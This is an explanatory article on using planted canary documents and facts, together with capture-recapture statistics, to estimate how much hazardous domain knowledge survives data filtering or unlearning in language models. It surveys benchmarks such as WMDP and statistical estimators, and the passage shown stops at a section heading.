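# Planted canaries as a statistical tool for estimating residual hazardous knowledge in language models

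## What would planted canaries measure, and why is it hard to measure directly?

In machine learning, a canary is an artificial item that someone adds to a model's training data to test later what the model retains of it. The item may be a random string, an invented fact, or a trigger, which is an input pattern that makes the trained model give a planted response. Privacy researchers plant canaries to find out how much of its training text a language model can repeat.

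Companies that build language models try to keep certain dangerous knowledge out of them, chiefly knowledge that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The knowledge a developer wants to keep out is the target domain, and whatever the model still holds of it after the developer's efforts is residual hazardous knowledge. Developers have no direct way to measure this, but canaries might let them estimate it. They would mix harmless canaries into the dangerous material beforehand, count how many survive, and use the survival rate to estimate how much of the dangerous knowledge remains.

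### How knowledge enters a model, and how developers try to keep it out

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of a text. The model learns facts as a by-product, because storing a person's birthplace, for example, improves its predictions on sentences that mention it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, compare this process to lossy compression, in which part of the training text is lost. They also distinguish knowing a fact, which means being able to use it in any wording, from memorizing a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" and only being able to reproduce it.

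To study how language models learn facts, researchers trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on sentences worded differently from the training text. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. They then made no progress for a while before they began to attach particular facts to particular people. Since the people did not exist, anything a model got right about them beyond those statistics had to come from the training text. This also makes invented facts attractive as canaries.

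*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers injected fictional facts during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Each exposure left a small trace that faded unless the fact appeared again.

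Data filtering removes target-domain text from the corpus before or during training. The filter described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) first checks every document against a list of tell-tale biological terms and keeps those containing fewer than two of them. A classifier, which is a small separate model, then scores the remaining documents and discards those above a threshold. Filter recall is the share of target-domain documents that a filter catches. Most leading developers do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). But O'Brien and colleagues found no precise account in the companies' disclosures of what any of them had removed or how it had judged the result.

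Unlearning acts on a model that already exists. It changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) states the aim as a condition on the model's uncertainty:

$$H(Y \mid X, R; D) \approx H(Y \mid X, R; D \setminus F)$$

Here $F$ is the fact to remove, $X$ its subject, $R$ the relation in question, $Y$ the possible answers and $D$ the training data. $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across the possible answers. If the fact is a certain historian's birthplace, the treated model's answers should have about the same entropy as those of a reference model trained in the same way on everything except that fact. For a large system, producing the reference model means paying for training twice. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, guarantees based on retraining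 are usually infeasible for language models, so researchers rely on benchmark scores instead.

### Why nobody can list what remains

A statement such as "the model still knows a tenth of the subject" needs a denominator, and no one has a complete inventory of a hazardous domain. Such a domain has no clear boundary, since the same laboratory technique can serve vaccine research and weapons work. Writing the inventory would also be dangerous because it would help attackers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave this as a reason for not building a test out of truly sensitive material.

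Even a full list of questions would not settle how much hazardous knowledge a model contains, because some of that knowledge may not appear in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. The classifier detected more knowledge than any measure based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40 percent (14 percent for one model, 57 for another). For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

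Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a similar gap in much larger models without looking inside them. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer questions about it in other wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, the models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly. A tester can therefore get quite different counts from the same model by asking in different ways. This difficulty carries over to a filtered or unlearned domain, but the percentages do not, because both studies used harmless facts that no one had tried to remove.

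A model may also work out a fact that its training text never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that models can piece together hidden information from hints scattered across many documents. In one task, a model identified an unnamed city as Paris. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) raises the same problem for unlearning, where related facts left in the model may let someone infer the deleted one.

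### The WMDP benchmark

In practice, developers use a test as a stand-in for the inventory. The most common one is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of four-choice questions. Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants describe how an attacker might proceed in biology, computer security or chemistry, then write questions on what the attacker would need to know. The questions cover a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Experts removed whatever they considered sensitive, including 122 biology questions that the team kept as a private set.

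The WMDP paper lists 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Later users report smaller numbers. Amazon still used WMDP to measure recall of hazardous knowledge in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), which gives 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions. Random guessing scores 25 percent, and researchers treat a drop towards that level as a sign that the knowledge has been removed. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark lowered one small model's score on the biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 percent.

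Some of the score doesn't reflect knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right. The usual correction for guessing on a four-choice test is $k = (s - 0.25)/0.75$, where $s$ is the score and $k$ the share of answers actually known. A score of 46 percent would give $k = 0.28$, even though picking the longest answer requires no biology. O'Brien and colleagues also set aside 405 questions, nearly a third of the set, because three other language models could guess the answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions for a more robust version of the test.

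The harder problem is that the questions are not a random sample from a known population, which is what allows survey statisticians to generalize. WMDP chose its questions by judgment. It has 345 on viral vectors and 281 on enhanced pathogens, based on its threat models, so those counts don't show how much hazardous knowledge lies in each area. A corrected score of 40 percent therefore does not mean that the model knows 40 percent of the target domain, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this.

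The test is also partly circular. Li and colleagues assembled their biology text for unlearning from papers they had used to write the questions, and O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter terms from the same collection. The test therefore covers the material that the removal effort probably targeted most heavily. Knowledge from other kinds of papers, or knowledge worded differently, could remain in the model without affecting the score.

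### The canary idea in a small example

Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about beekeeping. Before filtering the corpus, the developer makes up 200 facts, such as that the Tarrow hive has eleven frames and that the beekeepers of Osmeth feed their colonies pear syrup in March. The developer puts each fact into five short documents written like ordinary texts on bees, for a total of 1,000. The filter then runs over the whole corpus and misses 100 of these documents. After training, the developer asks the model about all 200 facts, and it answers correctly for 30.

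The developer now knows that 10 percent of the planted documents passed the filter and that 15 percent of the planted facts can still be recovered from the model. If real beekeeping facts pass the filter and are learned at the same rates as the planted ones, about 15 percent of them survived as well. Biologists use similar reasoning in capture-recapture, where they mark fish and count the marked ones in a later catch. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) also describes this method as a way to check how complete a database is. For unlearning, the developer would follow much the same procedure but count the surviving planted facts after the unlearning run.

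Canaries are useful because the developer wrote the list and so knows the exact denominator, and because few of the answers could have come from another source or a lucky guess. The method's weak point is its assumption that canaries are representative, meaning that they disappear and persist at the same rate as the material they stand for. Canaries also don't remove the problem of silent knowledge, since the model may have stored a planted fact but fail to produce it.

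### Documents, facts and danger

"Ten percent got through" can refer to three quantities, two of which appear in the example. The first is the share of target documents that pass the filter, which is one minus filter recall. It describes the filter and the corpus, so a developer could measure it with planted documents before any model exists. The second is the share of target facts that the trained model can still produce. The third is the remaining danger, meaning how much the model could help someone do harm.

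The share of hazardous documents that a filter misses is a poor guide to the share of hazardous facts that reach the model, mainly because texts repeat each other. If a fact appears in $n$ documents and the filter misses each one independently with probability $m$, at least one copy gets through with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. With a miss rate of 2 percent, a fact that appears once has a 2 percent chance of reaching the model, while one that appears in 50 documents has a chance of about 64 percent. Real filters do not err independently, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they tried to filter Spanish out of a bilingual set of children's stories. The benefit of filtering shrank quickly once even a few Spanish samples slipped past. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model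 trained on English documents, picked up basic French from stray snippets inside them. A filter that judges whole documents could easily leave such snippets in place.

The documents can also lead to an overestimate of what the model knows. Learning depends heavily on repetition, so the model may never learn a fact that slips through only once.

Inferring how dangerous a model is from the facts it knows is even harder. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Conversely, O'Brien and colleagues found that models with little hazardous knowledge could still use such information when the prompt supplied it. Some facts also matter more than others, and a model that has lost 95 percent of the facts in a domain might have kept the few that are hardest to find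 elsewhere. A count of harmless canaries is therefore evidence about documents and facts, and at most indirect evidence about danger.

### What researchers have and have not published

Privacy and memorization researchers have written extensively about canaries. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports that inserting additional canaries can greatly increase memorization, which makes it difficult to generalize from canaries to real data. Other researchers plant invented facts to study learning. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) scattered biographies of 20,000 fictional people through ordinary web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, to measure how well models learn rare facts. Software testing has an established technique called seeding, in which testers add known faults to a program and see what share of them a search finds. *Inferring the size of the causal universe*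 (2018) mentions the related use of capture-recapture to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase.

The closest statistical method estimates a model's unseen knowledge from how often its answers recur, without planting anything. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models thousands of times to name theorems or diseases, checked the names against reference works, and counted how many appeared once, twice and so on. Many items appearing only once suggest that many more remain unseen, so the researchers used these counts to estimate how many would appear with a hundred times as much further questioning. One model named 1,777 of an estimated 7,564 diseases. The researchers report that models typically named 20 to 50 percent of the estimated total, although individual results in their table range from 19 to 100 percent. The method requires a model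 that answers freely, and many models refuse questions about weapons.

Searches of arXiv on December 6, 2026 found no study that used planted canaries to estimate how much knowledge of a hazardous domain remains after filtering or unlearning. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, and a company could have run such a test without publishing it. On the public record, then, using canaries this way still rests on analogy with work done for other purposes.

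## How can planted items show how many others were missed?

Statisticians developed the arithmetic to estimate populations that nobody could count directly. Krebs (2021), in *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations*, traces the idea to John Graunt, who used it to estimate the population of London in 1662. The Danish fisheries biologist C.G.J. Petersen brought it to ecology in 1896 by tagging fish, and in 1930 Frederick Lincoln used returned bands to estimate the number of ducks. The basic estimate is named after Petersen and Lincoln.

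### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

A biologist nets 200 fish in a lake, marks them and lets them go. Some days later she nets 150 fish, and 30 of them are marked. The second netting caught 30 of the 200 marked fish, or 15 percent. If unmarked fish were just as likely to be caught, the 150 fish are about 15 percent of all the fish in the lake, and the lake holds about 1,000.

Let $M$ be the number of marked items, $C$ the size of the second catch, $R$ the number of marked items in it, and $N$ the unknown size of the population. The claim that marked and unmarked items are caught at the same rate then reads

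$$\frac{R}{M} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{MC}{R}.$$

The hat over $N$ means that it is an estimate. The formula multiplies the number marked by the number caught and divides by the number of marked items caught. It holds only if marking an item doesn't change its chance of being caught and the population stays the same between the two catches.

Even then, the estimate depends a good deal on chance. Krebs illustrates this with an artificial population of 1,000, of which 400 are marked. When the second catch had only 50 individuals, 487 of 500 repetitions gave an estimate between 705 and 1,570. With a second catch of 400, 478 of 500 estimates fell between 910 and 1,105.

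### Why small counts need Chapman's correction

The plain formula also gives estimates that are too high on average, because $R$ is in the denominator, and the error can be large in small samples. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, gives an example with a true population of 100, of which 20 are marked, and a catch of 25. On average, the catch should contain five marked items, which gives the correct estimate of 100. Catching four gives 125, which is 25 too high, while catching six gives 83, which is only 17 too low, so the errors do not cancel. If the catch contains no marked items, the formula divides by zero.

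The statistician D.G. Chapman studied this bias in 1951. The corrected estimate that bears his name is

$$\hat N = \frac{(M+1)(C+1)}{R+1} - 1.$$

The added ones look arbitrary, but they follow from the way $R$ varies. Drawing a random catch of $C$ items from a population of $N$, of which $M$ are marked, is like drawing balls from an urn without putting any back. The chance of getting exactly $r$ marked items is

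$$P(R=r)=\frac{\binom{M}{r}\binom{N-M}{C-r}}{\binom{N}{C}},$$

where $\binom{M}{r}$ is the number of ways to choose $r$ items out of $M$. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The average of $1/R$ under it has no simple form. The average of $1/(R+1)$ does, because $\frac{1}{r+1}\binom{M}{r}$ equals $\frac{1}{M+1}\binom{M+1}{r+1}$, and the terms then add up to

$$E\left[\frac{1}{R+1}\right] = \frac{N+1}{(M+1)(C+1)}$$

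as long as $M + C$ is at least as large as $N$. Multiplying by $(M+1)(C+1)$ and subtracting one leaves exactly $N$, so the corrected estimate is right on average. In smaller samples a remainder is left over, which depends on the chance of catching no marked item at all. Krebs gives seven recaptures as the point from which that remainder hardly matters.

The 1977 report gives the example of a program with 270 errors, in which two people find 60 each. Estimates from the plain formula average 284, and those from the corrected formula average 270. The correction does much less to reduce the scatter, since a single corrected estimate is still typically off by about 60.

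### Mills's planted bugs

In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM applied the method to software, with planting in place of catching and marking. As Pfleeger (1998) describes it in *Software Quality*, one member of a test team plants a known number of bugs in a program, and the others, who do not know what was planted, look for as many bugs as they can. The testers can then calculate what share of the planted bugs they found. They cannot know this share for the program's own bugs (its native bugs), so they assume it is the same.

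If the testers find $R$ of $M$ planted bugs and $n$ native ones, the estimated number of native bugs is $Mn/R$. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula again. The population now consists of planted and native bugs together and the catch is $n + R$, so subtracting the planted bugs from the estimated total gives

$$\frac{M(n+R)}{R} - M = \frac{Mn}{R}.$$

Suppose the team plants 100 bugs, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 native bugs. If the testers also found 80 percent of the native bugs, the program started with $100 \times 40/80 = 50$ native bugs, and 10 remain.

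In Chapman's formula, $M$ is 100, $C$ is 120 and $R$ is 80, so the estimated total is $101 \times 121/81 - 1$, or about 149.9. Subtracting the 100 planted bugs leaves 49.9 native ones, of which 9.9 are still unfound. The correction is negligible with counts this large, but it matters when the testers find very little. If the team had planted 10 bugs and the testers had found one of them along with four native bugs, the plain formula would give 40 native bugs and Chapman's would give 22.

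### How far to trust the number

A team that estimates 10 remaining bugs still doesn't know whether 5 or 20 would be surprising. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) credits Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) with deriving maximum-likelihood estimates for seeding that use only the totals of planted and native faults found. A maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of $N$ that makes the observed result most probable. In the urn model it is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, rounded down to a whole number.

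Confidence limits extend the same reasoning to a range. For every possible $N$, one asks how surprising the observed $R$ would be, and keeps the values of $N$ for which it would not be very surprising. The 1977 report does this by treating $R$ as roughly bell-shaped around its mean $MC/N$, with variance

$$\frac{MC\,(N-M)(N-C)}{N^2(N-1)}.$$

The 95 percent range includes every $N$ for which $R$ lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. In the worked example, this gives a total of about 143 to 160 bugs, of which 43 to 60 are native. Since the testers have removed 40 native bugs, between 3 and 20 remain. The team wanted to know how many remain, but it knows this only to within a factor of six or seven, even though it knows the original number of native bugs to within about a fifth.

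The range widens quickly as the counts shrink. In one of the report's examples, two people find 25 errors each and have four in common. The estimate is 156 errors in total, with 90 percent limits of 88 and 328. *Confidence Intervals for a Population Size Based on Capture-Recapture Data* (Dang, Krishnamoorthy and Lv, 2021) proposes a simple approximation for such limits, based on the hypergeometric distribution.

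All these limits account only for sampling error. They would be just as narrow if the planted bugs were far easier to find than the native ones. An experiment with 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, summarized in *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, found that both planted and native errors can be arbitrarily but not equally hard to locate. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) accordingly warns against putting too much confidence in an estimate of remaining faults, though it prefers an estimate with known weaknesses to a guess.

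### When the testers find all the planted bugs, or none

If the testers find every planted bug and no native ones, the formula gives an estimate of zero native bugs. Mills attached a confidence level to this estimate, which Pfleeger gives as $M/(M+1)$ for $M$ planted bugs. Ten planted bugs give 91 percent confidence, and meeting a contract requirement of 98 percent takes 49.

If the program did contain one native bug, as hard to find as the planted ones, it would have escaped only by being the last of $M + 1$ bugs in the order of discovery, which has a probability of $1/(M+1)$. The confidence level is therefore the probability that the test would have exposed a single remaining bug, not the probability that the program has no faults, as Pfleeger describes it. How likely the program is to be free of bugs also depends on how many bugs such programs usually have. Mills's figure is also available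 only once the testers have found every planted bug, a condition that F.R. Richards removed in a version he proposed in 1974.

An imperfect search can also find every planted bug. If a search misses each bug independently with probability $p$, it finds all $M$ planted bugs with probability $(1-p)^M$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/M$, the largest miss rate that a perfect score does not rule out at the 95 percent level. After finding 100 out of 100, the testers might still be missing up to 3 percent of all bugs, which could be dozens in a program with thousands of native bugs.

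Finding none of the planted bugs is much less informative about the program. By the same calculation, a search that finds 0 out of 100 probably catches less than 3 percent of such bugs, so if the testers found no native bugs either, the program could contain none or a great many. The 1977 report substitutes one half for the zero so that the plain formula still gives a number, and describes this choice as arbitrary. Chapman's formula also gives a number, but there is no good reason to expect it to be close to the truth.

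If the testers find some native bugs but no planted ones, they can still estimate a lower limit on the number of native bugs. Suppose they find five native bugs and none of the 100 planted ones. If both kinds were equally easy to find and there were fewer than about 120 native bugs, such a result would occur less than one time in twenty. The result gives no upper limit. The testers should also consider the simpler explanation that the planted bugs were harder to find than the native ones.

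### When planting is worth the trouble

Testers can also estimate the number of bugs without planting any. In what Lloyd and colleagues call a removal design, testers correct each fault as they find it and track how quickly they find new ones. If discoveries slow down, few faults are probably left. In a recapture design, testers also correct each fault, but they leave a counter there to record every later visit. They can add planted faults to either design.

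Removal is weak because it has to estimate both the number of faults and the rate at which the search finds them from one series of discoveries. A short list of failures may mean that the program has few faults or that the search finds them slowly. Planted faults and repeat visits help distinguish these cases by letting testers measure the rate directly, since the testers know how many such faults there are to find.

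Lloyd and colleagues checked their theory by simulating a program with 400 native faults, 500 times for each setting. The table gives their results for the removal design at the lightest and heaviest levels of testing, which would find about 18 and 83 percent of the faults on average.

| Faults planted | Runs with no finite estimate (18% found) | Standard error (18% found) | Standard error (83% found) |
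|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 111 | 19.6 |
| 40 | 32% | 108 | 17.1 |
| 200 | none reported | 75 | 12.9 |
| 400 | none reported | 61 | 11.3 |

After light testing without planted faults, more than half the runs gave no usable estimate, because discoveries seemed to be speeding up and the calculation diverged. The standard errors exclude these failed runs, so the first two rows look better than they should. The theoretical standard error after light testing without planted faults is 737, almost twice the number of faults being estimated.

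Planting reduces the error even after heavy testing, but Lloyd and colleagues conclude that once testers have found about two thirds of the faults, spending the same effort on native faults would do as much good. They assume that finding a planted fault takes as much effort as finding a native one. When testers have found only a small share of the faults, even a few planted ones greatly improve the estimate relative to the effort. By the same comparison, removal is better than recapture after thorough testing, but recapture is better after light testing with few planted faults.

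They add that assuming equal costs may not always be reasonable. The assumption would be a poor one for a data filter, which processes a planted document as easily as any other. Their findings on accuracy are therefore more relevant to canaries than their advice on when to stop planting.

### Comparing several searchers

Two people searching independently can replace the planted items. M. Hyman proposed this for software around the time of Mills's suggestion. The bugs one person finds serve as the marked sample, and the bugs the other finds serve as the second catch.

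In Pfleeger's example, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The first group found 15 of the second group's 30 faults, so its success rate is about one half. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 50, which is the Lincoln-Petersen result $25 \times 30/15$. Together the groups found 40 different faults, which would leave 10 that neither found.

Here every marked item is a real bug, so nobody has to invent convincing ones. But the method works only if the searchers don't share blind spots. If both find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

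Adding searchers makes the estimate more precise because there are more pairs of lists to compare. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, three people each find 25 errors, and their three pairs of lists have 4, 11 and 6 errors in common, an average of 7. The estimated total is 89 errors, with 90 percent limits of about 70 and 120. A single pair with 7 errors in common gives the same estimate but wider limits, 62 and 148.

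### Counting how often items recur

A single searcher can also estimate how many items were missed if the same items can turn up repeatedly. In the 1940s Alexander Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in British Malaya for two years, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. Fisher alternately added and subtracted these counts to get an estimate of $118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots = 75$ new species.

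To see why this works, suppose that a trapper catches a certain species $\lambda$ times on average in two years, at random moments. The chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is $e^{-\lambda}(1-e^{-\lambda})$. Written out as a series, this is

$$e^{-\lambda}\lambda - \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^2}{2!} + \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

The terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first two years. Adding up each term over all species gives the expected number of species caught that many times. The trapper can observe these numbers without knowing $\lambda$ for any species.

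I.J. Good published the related Good-Turing estimate in 1953. In its simplest form, it gives the chance that the next observation will be a new item as roughly the number of items seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 50 items have appeared exactly once in 1,000 observations, the next one has about a 5% chance of being new.

Looking further ahead is harder. For $t$ times as much further searching, the sum becomes $tn_1 - t^2n_2 + t^3n_3 - \dots$, where $n_s$ is the number of items seen exactly $s$ times. With $t = 100$, every item seen three times adds a million to the estimate, and any accident in the counts swamps the answer. Statisticians therefore reduce the weights. The smoothed version multiplies $n_s$ by

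$$h_s = -(-t)^s\,P\left(\mathrm{Bin}\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right),$$

and ignores items seen more than $k$ times. The last factor is the chance of at least $s$ successes in $k$ tries, each with probability $1/(t+1)$. For $t = 100$ and $k = 8$, the first three weights shrink from 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000 to about 8, −26 and 52. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted introduced this kind of estimator in 1976 to ask how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.

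### KnowSum: estimating what models did not show

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li and colleagues present KnowSum, a method that treats a language model's answers like Corbet's butterflies. After the tester collects and checks the answers, KnowSum merges different names for the same thing and applies the smoothed estimator to the counts.

For mathematics, the researchers asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems. They checked the names against Wikipedia, MathSciNet and ProofWiki, and treated two names as one theorem if both led to the same page. For medicine, they made 3,000 requests for 50 diseases each and used the identifiers in a standard disease catalog. They set $t$ to 100 throughout, and chose $k$ from 6, 8 and 10 by testing which predicted best.

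Including the estimated unseen items changed the ranking of the models. ChatGPT-3.5-turbo named 868 theorems and ChatGPT-4o only 702, but more of ChatGPT-4o's theorems were rare, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. In another test, the models searched for medical literature on 340 biomedical questions, and the researchers counted the subject keywords of the relevant documents they retrieved. The models typically showed about a quarter of the keywords they were estimated to be able to reach. When they had to answer the questions, the share was about 11 percent.

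The researchers tested the estimator by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. Over 100 different splits, the predictions were very close. However, the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, whereas the published totals extrapolate to 100 times the observed sample. The researchers report that the estimates become more variable as $t$ grows, and they level off at around 80. Levelling off shows that the estimate is stable, but the test gives no direct evidence that it is correct that far beyond the data.

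The totals may also measure something other than knowledge. KnowSum estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, knows 241 theorems, and that a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters knows 1,331. The small model probably doesn't know five times as much mathematics. More likely, DeepSeek-V3 kept repeating the same famous theorems. In discussing DeepSeek-V3's low counts on an open-ended task, the KnowSum paper suggests that the model's answers vary little. The paper also reports that clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimated total. The estimate therefore describes what one way of asking would eventually bring out, which may be much less than the model has stored. It also counts only names, and the paper notes that knowing a theorem's name does not mean understanding the theorem.

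### What the terms would mean for a filter or an unlearning run

In a test of a data filter, the filter would be the searcher and the planted documents would be the planted bugs. In a test of unlearning, the unlearning run would be the searcher and the invented facts the model learned beforehand would be the planted bugs.

| Term | Data filter | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted items ($M$) | Canary documents in the corpus | Canary facts the model knew before the run |
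| Planted items found ($R$) | Canary documents the filter removed | Canary facts the model can no longer produce |
| Native items found ($n$) | Real target-domain documents the filter removed | Real target-domain facts the model lost |
| Native items missed | Real target-domain documents still in the corpus | Real target-domain facts the model still has |

A developer can count most of what the table lists for a filter, but has to estimate the last row. In the beekeeping example, the filter removed 900 of the 1,000 canary documents. If it also removed 45,000 real texts on beekeeping, the estimate is $1{,}000 \times 45{,}000/900 = 50{,}000$ such texts in all, with 5,000 still in the corpus. The 45,000 must exclude texts on other subjects that the filter removed by mistake.

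For unlearning, $n$ is missing as well, because nobody has a full list of the real facts the model lost. The canaries could then give only a survival rate, like the 15 percent in the beekeeping example, not the number of surviving facts. If none of 200 canary facts survived, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the survival rate for similar facts would still be about 1.5 percent.

For the methods that plant nothing, two independent filters would correspond to two searchers with overlapping lists, and repeatedly questioning the finished model would correspond to Corbet's trapping.

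## When do such estimates go wrong?

Estimates from marked or planted items hold only under certain conditions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a paper on deaths in the Gaza conflict, lists four: the population stays the same between samples, every member has the same chance of capture, the samples are independent, and nobody mistakes one member for another. If the method uses tags, they must also stay on.

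In the earlier example, a lake has 1,000 fish, 200 of them marked, so a second catch of 150 should contain 30 marked fish. The table shows the Lincoln-Petersen estimate when one condition fails and the others hold, ignoring random variation.

| Condition | How it fails | Marked fish counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fails | | 30 | 1,000 |
| Closed population | 200 fish die, 40 of them marked, and 200 new ones arrive | 24 | 1,250 |
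| Equal chance of capture | Half the fish are three times as easy to net as the rest | 37.5 | 800 |
| Independent samples | Fish that have been in the net once avoid it, and are half as easy to catch as the rest | 16.7 | 1,800 |
| Independent samples | Fish that have been in the net once are twice as easy to catch as the rest | 50 | 600 |
| Lasting marks | 20 marked fish lose their tags | 27 | 1,111 |
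| Correct identification | The biologist overlooks 3 tags | 27 | 1,111 |
| Correct identification | The biologist mistakes 3 scars for marks | 33 | 909 |

The biologist sees only the number of marked fish in the catch. If that number is too low for any reason, the estimate is too high, and vice versa. Two failures can cancel out or add up, and the biologist can't tell from the count alone which failures occurred.

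### When the population changes

If some fish die but none arrive, and marked fish die at the same rate as the others, the formula gives the number in the lake at the time of marking. If some arrive but none die, it gives the number at the second catch. If fish both die and arrive, as in the table, the estimate can be higher than the true number at either time.

Software inspections, in which several people read the same document to find mistakes, avoid this problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) points out that all the inspectors face the same defects. A data filter would also avoid it if the developer left the corpus unchanged between planting the canaries and running the filter.

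### When some items are easier to find

Unequal chances of capture distort the estimate most when the same items are easy for everyone. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and a tester has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy bug and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. Two testers working separately would each find about 50 bugs and have 41 in common, so the estimate is $50 \times 50/41$, or about 61. Together they would have found 59, so they would conclude that two bugs are left, when there are 41.

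The size of the error follows from a general formula. If $p$ is an item's chance of turning up in the first search and $q$ its chance in the second, then in a large population

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{cov}(p,q)}{\bar p\,\bar q}},$$

where the bars stand for averages over all items. The covariance, $\mathrm{cov}(p,q)$, is positive if items that are easy in one search tend to be easy in the other. In the example it is 0.16 and both averages are 0.5, which gives $100/1.64$, or 61 again.

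If the first sample is random, $p$ is the same for every item and the covariance is zero. The second search can then be uneven to any degree without biasing the estimate. Planted bugs therefore don't all have to be equally hard to find, as long as testers find the same share of planted bugs as of native ones.

If testers find different shares of the planted and native bugs, the estimated total number of native bugs is off by the ratio of those shares. In Mills's example, testers found 80 of 100 planted bugs and 40 native ones, so they estimated that the program started with 50 native bugs and that 10 remained. If they found native bugs only half as often as planted ones, the program started with 100 native bugs and 60 remained.

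A much smaller difference can still badly distort the estimate of what remains. In the beekeeping example, the filter removed 90 percent of the canary documents and 45,000 real texts, which suggested that 5,000 of 50,000 real texts remained. If the filter caught only 75 percent of the real texts, there were 60,000 to begin with. The estimated total is then only a sixth too low, but 15,000 texts remain in the corpus, three times the estimate. The better a filter performs on the canaries, the more the estimated remainder depends on the assumption that it performs equally well on real texts.

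Automatic searches can find some kinds of items far more reliably than others. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a proof use which others. The proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, was produced by Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A simple text search found 97.3 percent of the uses within a file, but only 16.1 percent of those between files. A combined estimate describes neither kind accurately, so they recommend a separate estimate for each.

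In 1993, Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta proposed a similar remedy for software, grouping faults that are about equally easy to find. According to a column published by USENIX, a computing association, each group has to be large enough that more than one reviewer finds some of its faults. A developer could likewise compare canaries with real documents of the same type and length, but this would only help with differences the developer knows about.

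### When searches are not independent

Two searches also overlap too much if one influences the other, for example because two inspectors talk while they work, and the estimate is then too low. If each inspector specializes in a different kind of defect, the searches overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a worked example of the first case. In a sample of 2,000 prediction markets, a keyword search flagged 49, a search based on meaning flagged 56, and both flagged 30. Chapman's formula gives a total of 91, with 95 percent limits of 78 and 104. But the two searches tend to flag the same markets, which biases the estimate downwards, so the paper uses it only as a diagnostic.

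Takamatsu and colleagues found the second case in earlier work on mathematics textbooks, where they searched for citations by label and by name. Textbook authors normally need only one of the two, so a citation found by one search was less likely to be found by the other. Only 21.4 percent of the citations found by label were also found by name, which made the estimated total too high. False matches in the search by name raised it further.

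Planting takes away the need for two independent searchers, but not the need for equal rates of capture.

### When marks disappear or get confused

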